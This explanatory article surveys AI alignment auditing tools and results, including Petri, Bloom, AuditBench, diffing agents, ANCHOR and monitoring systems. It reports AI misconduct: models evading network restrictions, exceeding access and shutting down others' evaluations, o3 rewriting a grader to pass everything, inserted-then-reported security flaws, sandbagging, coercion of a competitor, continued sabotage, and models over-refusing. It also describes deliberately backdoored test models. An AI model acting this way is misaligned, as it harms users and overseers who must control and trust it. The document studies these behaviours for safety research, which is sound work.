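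Petri's auditor can only talk to its target. In July 2025, a few months before Petri's release, Anthropic had described three agents with different jobs, and one of them could examine much more than conversation. Anthropic gave them the following access:

| | Investigator | Evaluation agent | Red-teaming agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with | A model with an unknown flaw | A written description of a behaviour | A seed instruction |
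| Can use | Chat, the target's training data and tools that read its internal activity | The target and a coding agent | System prompts, invented tools, prefilling and rewinding |
| Produces | A report on the flaw and its cause | A working test of the behaviour | Many transcripts for a person to review |
| Common weakness | Clings to an early idea | Small samples and too many measures | Unrealistic prompts and easy coding tasks |

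The investigator's main task was to identify the biases planted in a model and trace them to invented documents in its training data. The model had 53 of these biases, such as always preferring recipes that contain chocolate. In one run described by Anthropic, tools that read the model's internal activity suggested that it recommended bottled water too often. The investigator then asked the model for advice on a trip to Switzerland, and the model told it to pack bottled water.

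The investigator needed either those tools or a search of the training data to find the root cause. A developer can provide both for its own model, but an outside auditor who can only send messages usually has neither. The investigator also lost track of long investigations and often failed to look past the first page of search results. Anthropic pooled the findings of many investigators to make up for their tendency to settle on one idea too early. When tested on models meant for release, the investigator discovered that the models could produce harmful content, but it missed subtler behaviours such as blackmail.

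*AuditBench* (2026) includes a set of test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and a similar agent to investigate them. Researchers can swap the agent's tools, which range from simple prompting to methods that read the test model's internal activity.

The evaluation agent starts with a known behaviour to measure, such as one found by an investigation. It plans a test, writes the code, runs it and analyses the results. Anthropic checked whether these tests could tell a model with a planted behaviour from an ordinary one. They usually could, but the agent struggled to test for self-promotion, cheating on programming tests and deliberately poor work on safety research. Giving it an example of the behaviour made its tests worse.

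The red-teaming agent is the most similar to Petri. Anthropic built it for the assessment of Claude 4 and started its parallel conversations from many different ideas. This explores a wide range of behaviour, but it leaves people with many doubtful transcripts to read. The agent could also pick up the behaviour it was supposed to detect. In one conversation, the target had a planted habit of becoming more and more enthusiastic, and the agent became enthusiastic as well. Anthropic had written the planted behaviours into the targets' system prompts, so the agent sometimes got the answer from there, which wouldn't work for a flaw that came from training.

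### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

Once an audit has found a fault, the developer wants to know how common it is and whether the predecessor had it too. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, presented a tool that takes one behaviour and tests it across many scenarios. It works in four stages:

1. One agent studies the description of the behaviour and any example transcripts.
2. An agent writes scenarios that might provoke the behaviour, each with a situation, a user and a system prompt.
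3. An auditor acts out the scenarios with the target, playing the user and simulating the tools.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and a second judge summarises the whole set.

Bloom's main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Bloom doesn't let its auditor rewind, because extra attempts at the hardest scenarios would make these rates hard to compare between models. The scenarios are designed to provoke the behaviour, so the rate doesn't measure how often users would encounter it in ordinary conversations.

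Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom with the same ten planted behaviours that Anthropic had used for its agents. In nine cases, Bloom gave clearly higher scores to the flawed version than to the ordinary model. The exception was self-promotion. The transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much, which made this behaviour a poor test of an auditor. The evaluation agent had also failed on self-promotion, possibly for the same reason.

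Bloom's scores depend on which models act as auditor and judge. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the model with the growing enthusiasm scored only about 1 point above the ordinary one, compared with about 6 points with other auditors. To compare judges, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and measured how closely each judge's ranking matched theirs, using a correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75, while Anthropic reports only 0.23 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The Claude models had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by correcting mistakes that those two models made.

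Rankings of models are steadier than the rates, but they can also change with the test settings. Gupta and colleagues measured how much four Claude models favoured themselves when asked to be neutral, and repeated the test with different settings. They compared the rankings using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when every ranking is the same and 0 when they show no overall agreement. It was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversations, but only 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the evaluating model did. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every version, while the order of the others changed. Anyone comparing a predecessor with its successor should therefore keep all these settings the same.

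Bloom won't find a fault that nobody has thought to describe. Gupta and colleagues also consider it unsuitable for questions with an objective answer, such as whether a program works, because the judge may not be capable enough to tell. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a version of Bloom that turns a behaviour description into seeds and a scoring guide, then passes them to Petri's auditor and judge, so researchers who use Petri can now run both kinds of audit in one system.

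### Comparing two models directly

Petri and Bloom can test a predecessor and its successor separately, but the researchers still have to decide what to look for. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team built *diffing agents*, auditors that search for any difference in behaviour between two models. An agent sends the same prompts to both models and can request up to five replies per prompt from each. It forms a theory about how they differ, tests it with new prompts and has ten turns to reach a conclusion. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical unless it finds strong evidence that they differ.

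The team ran the agent 50 times on each of several pairs of Gemini models and had another model pick the most interesting findings. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash was much better at writing to an exact length, but its short stories about brave people were all about men, many of them called Elias Thorne. Unlike Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused to explain how to make a weapon. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied with unsafe requests that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite always refused. A developer would want to know about that change before release, but other findings were trivial, such as an extra blank line at the end of every reply.

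To check the agent, the researchers gave it two copies of the same model, and it seldom reported a difference. They also planted behaviours that appeared only under certain conditions, such as replying in French to short prompts. The agent was better at spotting what had changed than at working out which conditions triggered the change.

Having a second model for comparison helped most when the change was subtle. The researchers made a model indent its code by two spaces instead of four, or write about 10% more than usual. The diffing agent, which could compare the two models, almost always did better than an auditor that could see only the altered one. Without a comparison, an auditor cannot tell that 10% more text is unusual for that model.

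Real differences can also distract the agent from the important one. The team tested the agent on a version of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, that other researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. The agent noticed that the model wrote shorter answers, used less formatting and was less likely to say it was an AI, but missed the assumption about the user. The team suspects that training a flaw into a model often causes side effects that are easier to see than the flaw.

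A diffing agent compares a new model with its predecessor, so it can show a developer what has changed since the last release but will miss faults that both models share. If both hide their mistakes, for example, the comparison will show no difference in that behavior. Finding an inherited fault requires auditing the new model on its own.

### Auditors that refuse the role

Some audits require the auditor to play a criminal, which ordinary models do badly. In *ANCHOR*, Song and Qi (2026) studied whether command-line agents, which write code, run programs and manage files with little supervision, would help a determined wrongdoer. They argue that a standard auditor may refuse the most serious scenarios or give up too easily when the target declines, and that both failures make the target look safer than it is.

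Song and Qi took their scenarios from crimes that had led to US court cases. One model extracted what each defendant had done from 5,770 court opinions and selected the cases in which a computer would have helped. A second model rewrote these as neutral requests, and a panel of three models, including the second, checked that each request still described the crime. Song and Qi read 30 of the 836 requests that passed. They judged that 26 kept the illegal intent and that the other four described steps that weren't explicitly illegal but would have helped someone commit the crime.

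The auditor is an open model that was trained on examples of manipulative behaviour and then rewarded for getting requests accepted without changing their purpose. In long sessions, it keeps a plan, inspects the files the target produces and changes its approach after a refusal. Separate judges score the outcome. The eight models tested often refused a direct request, but all eventually gave in when the auditor persisted.

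The applications in these tests were simulated, so the result shows what the agents were willing to attempt, not whether the crimes would have succeeded. ANCHOR also tests only harm that a user asks for, so a model that secretly sabotaged its developer might still do well. A model could also do badly because it did everything its users wanted, without having any aims of its own.

On a personality questionnaire, the specially trained auditor reported few manipulative traits under ordinary conditions, but many when the researchers told it the answers were for internal use only. Song and Qi take this as a sign that it had learned to deceive as a real criminal would. This result is also a good reason to leave the scoring to other models, as ANCHOR does.

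## Which models review which in practice?

Earlier models audit their successors in some reviews, but not all. Anthropic always used an earlier Claude model as its auditor until April 2026, when it let a new model carry out half of its own audit. Comparisons between companies use reviewers from several developers, and OpenAI has used its newest model to monitor its own agents.

### Anthropic's rule and its exception

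A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model and the tests run on it. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that its auditor had always been an earlier frontier model with reduced guardrails, though not necessarily the direct predecessor. The company used an earlier model to lower the risk of a model grading its own output too favourably.

If Anthropic had kept to this rule for Mythos Preview, it would have used a weaker auditor on its most capable model. As an auditor, Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at drawing out surprising and concerning behaviour, and its scenarios were more realistic. Anthropic therefore ran the audit twice, with about 1,150 scenario descriptions that researchers had mostly written by hand. In one run, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.6 was both auditor and judge. In the other, Mythos Preview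 filled both roles and audited another copy of itself.

The two runs produced about 2,300 sessions, and a single session could contain dozens of conversations. Anthropic averaged the results, so half the evidence behind each published score comes from the new model's review of itself. The comparison models also went through both runs, so Opus 4.6 audited itself in one and its successor audited it in the other.

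Anthropic reports that the choice of reviewer changed individual findings but not the overall trends, and that it saw no sign of either reviewer favouring itself. No measure showed Mythos Preview doing significantly worse than an earlier model under one reviewer and significantly better under the other. This is a weak test, however, because the results would pass it even if one reviewer rated the new model significantly worse and the other found no clear difference.

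The design also makes leniency hard to detect, because the auditor and the judge changed together. Suppose Opus 4.6 elicited misconduct in 20 sessions and, as judge, flagged all 20, while Mythos Preview elicited it in 30 sessions but leniently flagged only 20. Both runs would report 20 cases. To separate the judge's leniency from the auditor's success at eliciting misconduct, each judge would have to score both auditors' transcripts.

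The table shows reviews for which Anthropic has named the models involved:

| Target | Auditor | Judge | Sessions | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model in the Petri 2.0 comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 | 362 | January 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first run | Claude Opus 4.6 (helpful-only) | Claude Opus 4.6 (helpful-only) | About 1,150 | April 2026 |
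| Claude Mythos Preview, second run | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos Preview | About 1,150 | April 2026 |
| An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested with Petri 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 362 | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour during training | None, because training had already produced the transcripts | Claude Opus 4.6 | Several hundred thousand | April 2026 |

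Only the second and last rows are clear cases of a model's predecessor doing the whole review.

Anthropic has also run automated audits on later models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, calls Opus 5 the company's most aligned model so far on this audit, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Anthropic also used the audit in testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. These later audits may not have used the same combination of reviewers as the one in April.

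### What the internal audit adds to Petri

Anthropic's internal audit resembles Petri but has more scenarios and measures. The company keeps many of the scenarios private because published ones could end up in the training data of future models, which might then recognise the test.

For Mythos Preview, the auditor could also give the target real tools on isolated computers. Some sessions used a simple Linux desktop, and others used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. The coding sessions could include copies of the company's code and start from real sessions by Anthropic users.

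Some scenarios continued real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early version of Mythos Preview had behaved recklessly. This could bias comparisons between models, because a model that was equally reckless, but in different situations, would look safer. Anthropic expected any bias to slightly favour Claude Sonnet 4.6, which hadn't supplied any of the starting sessions. The results did not vary much depending on which model had produced the original session.

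### Reviewers from several developers

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic compared models from several companies, so it used a mixed group of reviewers. Two auditors each ran 181 scenarios on every target, which gave 362 transcripts per target. Three judges, each from a different developer, then scored every transcript, which gave 1,086 scores per target. Unlike the two runs on Mythos Preview, this design lets researchers change the judge while keeping the transcript the same.

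But the mixture didn't make every model's reviewers equally independent. These figures follow from the design:

| Target | Sessions run by its own developer's model | Scores given by its own developer's model | Scores with its own developer's model in either role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 181 of 362 | 362 of 1,086 | 724 of 1,086 |
| GPT-5.2 | 181 of 362 | 362 of 1,086 | 724 of 1,086 |
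| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 362 of 1,086 | 362 of 1,086 |
| Grok 4 | None | None | None |

GPT-5.2's predecessor, GPT-5.1, ran half of its sessions and gave a third of its scores. Opus 4.5 supplied a third of its own scores.

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall, while Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. Favouritism would produce this pattern, but so could real differences in how the models behave. In Grok 4's case, there is evidence beyond the scores that readers can check without trusting any of the judges. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that Grok 4 repeatedly did things nobody had asked for, then misrepresented them when questioned.

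By April, Anthropic had replaced all of these reviewers with newer models for its comparison of an early version of Mythos Preview with other companies' systems. That version was the best or close to the best on the safety measures. Each target still went through 362 sessions, but the new auditors may have been better at provoking misconduct, and the new judges may have been stricter. Measuring progress between the two dates therefore requires testing the older models again with the new reviewers.

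### The 2025 exchange

Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's models in the summer of 2025. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They published their results that August.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models on most measures, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. These refusals kept false answers low but made the models less useful.

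In the exchange, an outside company controlled both the scenarios and the scoring. In the Petri 2.0 comparison, a GPT model could be the auditor, but it followed instructions Anthropic had written. If Anthropic hadn't thought of a kind of misconduct, changing the auditor would probably not have revealed it. However, all the models in the exchange were already publicly available, so the results came too late to affect their release.

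### Reviewing behaviour during training

A model's predecessor is especially useful during training. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos Preview's training. A tool based on Opus 4.6 summarised them in stages and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers read summaries and the related transcripts at many points during training.

Most notably, the model sometimes got around network restrictions and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut to the answer. It attempted this in about one training episode in 2,000 and succeeded in about one in 10,000. In about one episode in 500, the tool flagged the model for gaining more access to its environment than the task allowed, for example by opening a command line from a program meant to offer only a graphical display.

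At those rates, a person who read 100 transcripts at random would probably see none of these behaviours. The predecessor made the search possible, but Anthropic still had to interpret the findings. Anthropic was concerned about the cheating but could not tell how it would carry over to real use.

### Monitoring models at work

Once employees start using a new model, Anthropic checks their sessions with an automated system, which gives it evidence from real use rather than from scenarios an auditor invented. In its report on Mythos Preview, the company said the system had found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's completions. The system also found a few clearly dishonest acts by earlier versions of the model. When employees asked these models to find security flaws in software, the models occasionally inserted flaws and reported them as if they had already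 been there.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, sets out a system with several layers for the company's internal traffic:

1. Activation probes read signals from inside the model.
2. A model reviews the activity.
3. An agent investigates.
4. An automated investigation follows.
5. People respond.

The order suggests that checks that need little compute cover the most traffic, while slower ones examine what looks suspicious. The aim is to let people step in before an incident gets worse. The agent's actions are real, so a late verdict may be of little use, whereas in an audit before release, researchers can discard a bad transcript and run the scenario again.

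An earlier version of OpenAI's monitor for coding agents used GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company's newest model at the time, so it could have been reviewing work by the same model. Using the newest model gave OpenAI its most capable reviewer, but it was the opposite of the rule Anthropic had followed in its audits.

OpenAI checks the October system using recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red teaming. Recorded incidents include only misconduct that somebody noticed. Simulated attacks can include new kinds of misconduct, but they may be easier to spot than real cases. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI said the latest version of its monitoring performed perfectly in a test where agents tried to sabotage code changes, but that it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in open-ended real traffic.

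In December, OpenAI described how this monitoring fits with its other tests. Fixed tests measure risks the company already knows about. Monitoring covers training and internal use, and OpenAI also simulates how a model would be used after release. Adversarial auditing puts the model's alignment under deliberate pressure. OpenAI says each method can reveal things the others miss.

### When Claude reviews the assessment

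Anthropic also uses Claude to comment on the company's conclusions. The July report on Opus 5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, each have a section of about a page called "Claude's review of this assessment". The section comes right after the main findings on safety and alignment.

Reviewing the assessment differs from auditing the new model because the reviewer can look for the researchers' mistakes or omissions. Suppose the company in the earlier example writes that Model B "almost never" hides its mistakes, although B did so in 20 of 1,000 test sessions. Model A could object to the wording from a draft of the report alone. But if the researchers had left out an experiment in which B did badly, A would need their files or internal discussions to find out.

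The value of such a review depends on which model wrote it, what that model could see, and whether the company published its objections in full. The new model would be commenting on a report about itself, while its predecessor might share the flaws that the researchers missed. A favourable review adds little if the reviewer saw only the evidence that the researchers chose to include.

A review of this kind can influence the company's risk assessment, but a person makes the final judgement. Anthropic says its experts write up their findings, ask for feedback within the company, and then pass the material to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides how the new model affects the most recent risk assessment.

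### Outside testers

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 internally, but it also gives outside groups access to its models before release. The UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 5's cyberattack skills and contributed to the alignment assessment. It also tested Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic says the institute has used Petri in its own research.

Outside testers can try situations that the developer's own audit covers poorly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put an early version of Mythos Preview in charge of a simulated vending machine business, with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as competitors. Under the instructions, only the most profitable agents would be allowed to keep operating. Mythos Preview turned one competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then tried to control that competitor's prices by threatening to cut off its supplies. Neither older model did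 this. Anthropic had done little testing of long sessions in which several models compete, so it treated the result as important evidence.

Other outside testers examined whether Mythos Preview would sabotage AI safety research. It never did so unprompted. But when they placed it in a session where sabotage had already begun, one early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic was disappointed by the result but considered it a fairly narrow weakness.

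OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine its tests as well as its models. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four participants. Their work covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This could reveal problems that replacing the reviewer would not fix, such as a scenario missing from the tests.

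### Where people still decide

People choose most of the scenarios, read some of the transcripts and decide what to do about the results. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic says its experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, while its tests generated tens or hundreds of thousands. On those figures, people probably read about one in a hundred. They also spent many hundreds of hours on the whole assessment.

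Anthropic had let employees use earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready. With Mythos Preview, it first kept the model out of tools such as Claude Code for 24 hours. Staff ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel, including a larger automated audit, and tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the files that would let someone run a copy. They found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended allowing internal use. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation before lifting the restriction.

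The 24-hour review missed the most serious problems. During later internal use, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with early versions of the model. In one case, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations, including those run by other people, despite specific warnings to be careful.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the review fell short. Its automated auditor had trouble imitating very long sessions, where the worst behaviour tended to occur. Such behaviour was also rare, so finding it required many sessions. The short deadline led staff to focus on the most obvious failures. The company plans to repeat the review for future models, with practice runs beforehand and more tests in the software that employees use.

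A model can do well in the audit and still not get a general release. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by nearly every measure, but gave access only to a limited group of partners for defensive work. It decided against a general release mainly because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws.

These decisions also rely on judgement that the published scores don't fully explain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is low. But he argues that the company collects a lot of data and then decides largely by feel whether a model has crossed one of its risk thresholds. For the threshold on new biological weapons, he wants Anthropic to say what result would have changed its decision.

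## How much misconduct do AI auditors find?

When researchers already know what is wrong with a model, they can measure how much an AI auditor misses, and the results vary widely. On one set of test models, an auditing agent identified the planted behaviour in about a fifth of its attempts on the hardest targets, and in almost nine out of ten on the easiest targets when it used the best tool. In logs of agents that cheated at programming tasks, the best judges caught nearly every case.

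### The auditing game

In an *auditing game*, one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. For a game published in March 2025, Anthropic gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective: to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. A reward model imitates human judgement and scores a chatbot's answers during training, so the chatbot learns to give answers that score well.

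The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make (53 in some later accounts). One was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even in an omelette. They trained Haiku on invented documents that described these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits. At first it readily admitted this aim, so the researchers also trained it never to admit it.

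Four teams of people then investigated the model. After some open-ended exploration, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the key step was finding the invented documents in the training data. In the best team, one researcher found them after 90 minutes. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

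The best team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Anthropic later found that simply searching the training data for text about AI models with concerning behaviour worked equally well. The autoencoder had an advantage when researchers started from a symptom, such as Haiku's recipe for a chocolate omelette. Searching the data for similar text only produced more recipes, but the features active while Haiku wrote the recipe included some about reward models' errors. Anthropic warns that there may be no small set of documents that fully explains a real flaw.

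### How Anthropic's agents did

Anthropic's investigator agent played the same game in runs of three to eight hours and succeeded in 13% of them. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent started from ten of the investigator's reports and pooled their findings. If ten runs each had an independent 13% chance of being right, at least one would be right 75% of the time. The gap between 42% and 75% suggests that the runs tended to fail in similar ways, or that the pooling agent often failed to recognise a correct answer in the reports. Even 42% may overestimate the success rate on new cases, because Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent.

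The evaluation agent's tests distinguished a model with the described behaviour from an ordinary one in 88% of runs. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports five runs on each of ten models, so 88% would be 44 runs out of 50. The figure measures how well the agent tests for a known flaw, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

The red-teaming agent made two attempts at each of 255 seed instructions, and a filter kept the 60 most concerning conversations. These conversations exposed 7 of the 10 planted behaviours. According to VentureBeat, the red-teaming and evaluation agents struggled with the same kinds of behaviour.

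The agents also audited models meant for release. The red-teaming agent found several of the behaviours that Anthropic described in its report on Claude 4, including a tendency for long conversations to drift into expressions of spiritual bliss. The investigator missed blackmail and excessive agency, where a model takes drastic steps that nobody asked for. Both behaviours probably appear only in specific situations.

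An AI search can also overlook relevant transcripts. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic had agents search about 141,000 transcripts, and in July 2026 it reported three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

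### The 56 models of AuditBench

A single test model is weak evidence, but building more takes a lot of work. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes measuring auditing tools by how much they improve an agent's success on a standard set of test models. In a reply to comments, Marks estimated that the model for the auditing game had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and that another of similar quality would take 1.5 to 3 months.

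*AuditBench*, released in early 2026, provides a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. The researchers used two methods to plant each of 14 behaviours and two methods to train the models to keep it secret. All the models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some flatter every user. Others favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, praise everything that Anthropic's researchers show them, or fake solutions to impossible programming problems by copying in the tests' expected answers.

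Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

According to *AuditBench*, models trained on documents confessed to their hidden behaviour on about 51% of test prompts at this stage, and those trained on examples on about 9%. The researchers therefore had one model play PRISM-4 with the hidden behaviour while another tried to trick it into confessing, and they rewrote any answer that contained a confession to remove it. Half the test models then trained on the rewritten answers. The other half also trained on the original confessions as answers to avoid, using a method called KTO, which reduced their confession rates to about 2% and 1%.

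The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write system prompts and chat with the target, and most versions also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model checked whether any of them was right. This scoring is generous, because a developer would still have to work out which guess was right. The researchers repeated this process 16 times for each target with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

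### Which tools helped

Three of the tools make the target write something other than an assistant's normal reply. *Text completion* has it continue raw text outside any chat, *user sampling* has it write the user's next message, and *prefilling* has it continue an answer that the auditor has begun. In the *scaffolded* version of each tool, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the results to the auditor.

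| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of a Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

User sampling worked especially well on the models that praise Anthropic's researchers. These models behave normally with everyone else, so the agent seldom noticed anything through ordinary chat. In user sampling, the target writes the user's messages, and it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies. Among models given the less thorough secrecy training, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the one trained on documents and 14 of 16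 on the one trained on examples.

The five tools that read or change the target's internal activity gave mixed results. Among models trained without KTO, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those trained on documents, but made little difference on those trained on examples. On models trained with KTO, they lowered the success rate by almost 4 percentage points.

The way a model was trained mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent identified 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models, trained on documents without KTO, and 22.2% in the hardest, trained on examples with KTO. Scaffolded text completion succeeded 87% and 83% of the time on the two groups trained on documents, which implies an average of about 31% on the other two. In the hardest group, no tool raised the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 points, and nine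 of the twelve lowered it. The researchers don't know which group is most like a future model with a real flaw.

Averages also hide large differences between targets. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher replying to Marks, expected most techniques to work either almost always or almost never on a given test model. Some results fit this. One of the models trained on documents argues against AI regulation, and the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat but 15 of 16 with scaffolded text completion.

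Later tools have also done better on models trained on documents. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented in 2026, tested a method that exploits fine-tuning's tendency to concentrate its changes in a small part of a model's computation. The method substantially improved results on models trained on documents but stayed near the baseline on models trained on examples.

### Asking the target to report itself

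Another approach is to train the target to describe its own flaw. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) created hundreds of models with known behaviours from one base model. They then trained one small add-on that made each model describe its behaviour. The add-on can be attached to other versions of the base model, including ones with behaviours that were not in its training data.

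With this tool, the auditing agent succeeded in 59% of its runs on the 56 models. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next best tool, but the revised version of *AuditBench* gives 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, so this tool may not really be better. The add-on gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

It was less good at explaining why a model misbehaved. On a rebuilt version of the model from the auditing game, it revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours over 100 questions, compared with 2 when the model answered without it. But the model never said it was trying to please a reward model. A developer who saw only the list might train away the 16 behaviours without addressing their cause.

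The add-on also revealed some signs that models were hiding their abilities. In an earlier game by the UK's AI Security Institute, human teams had tried ten methods and failed to identify these models reliably. With the add-on, the models described some form of hiding their abilities in 33% of their answers, compared with 16% for similar models that weren't hiding them. That difference would justify a closer look at a model but isn't enough to conclude that it is hiding its abilities.

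### Why good evidence may not help the agent

*AuditBench* also tested the tools without the agent, checking whether their output contained enough evidence to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results, which the paper calls the *tool-to-agent gap*.

One reason was that the agent didn't use the tools enough. It didn't try text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it could prefill the target's response, it often supplied opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded versions were better largely because one call produced a batch of varied prompts.

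Other tools distracted the agent. Steering a target towards honesty often made it admit to flaws it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. When the agent began with Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as in runs with ordinary chat. The summaries did help the agent identify models that give in to users who are wrong, which it did in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it identified models that secretly prioritise animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. Most of Petri's standard seeds involve chances for dramatic sabotage, so they weren't well suited to these 14 behaviours.

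The agent also sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For the models that fake programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but didn't check whether the target was copying the expected answers into its solutions. In another case, Petri's summaries directly described a model that became more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery. Checking a theory against the evidence is much easier than coming up with the right theory, so a more capable agent may get more from the same tools than Haiku 4.5 did.

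### Logs of agents that cheated

Judges do better when the misconduct is already in the transcript and they only have to recognise it. In October 2025, METR published MALT, a collection of labelled agent logs from advanced models working on METR's own benchmark tasks. METR tested AI judges against the labels, with generally good results.

A year later, Hall and Thompson repeated the test with two of METR's original judges, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have got them to do it, but kept METR's wording so the two studies would be comparable.

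In one case that every judge caught, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program to solve a contest problem. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grader and rewrote the scoring function so that every submission would pass. It wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would now treat every answer as correct. Cases like this don't show how well a judge would do if the target left its plan out of its reasoning.

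The sandbagging cases are more artificial. Researchers typically produced them by telling a model to do badly on purpose, then deleting any mention of that instruction from its reasoning. The 80% figure mostly describes these cases, and judges may do better or worse on a model that hides its abilities without being told to.

### Estimating misconduct and catching all of it

Suppose a company uses a judge with these rates, 80% detection and 5% false alarms, on 100,000 runs of its agents, and 1% of the runs contain misconduct:

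| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| No misconduct | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Only 14% of the flagged transcripts contain real misconduct, so people have to read about seven to find each case. The judge also misses 200 bad runs, about one in every 470 it clears.

The same judge can still give a good estimate of how common misconduct is, because the company doesn't need to know which runs are bad. If *q* is the share of runs that the judge flags, *d* its detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, then the share of runs with misconduct is:

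*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Here that gives (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 1%. The formula corrects both for the judge's mistakes that raise the count and for those that lower it.

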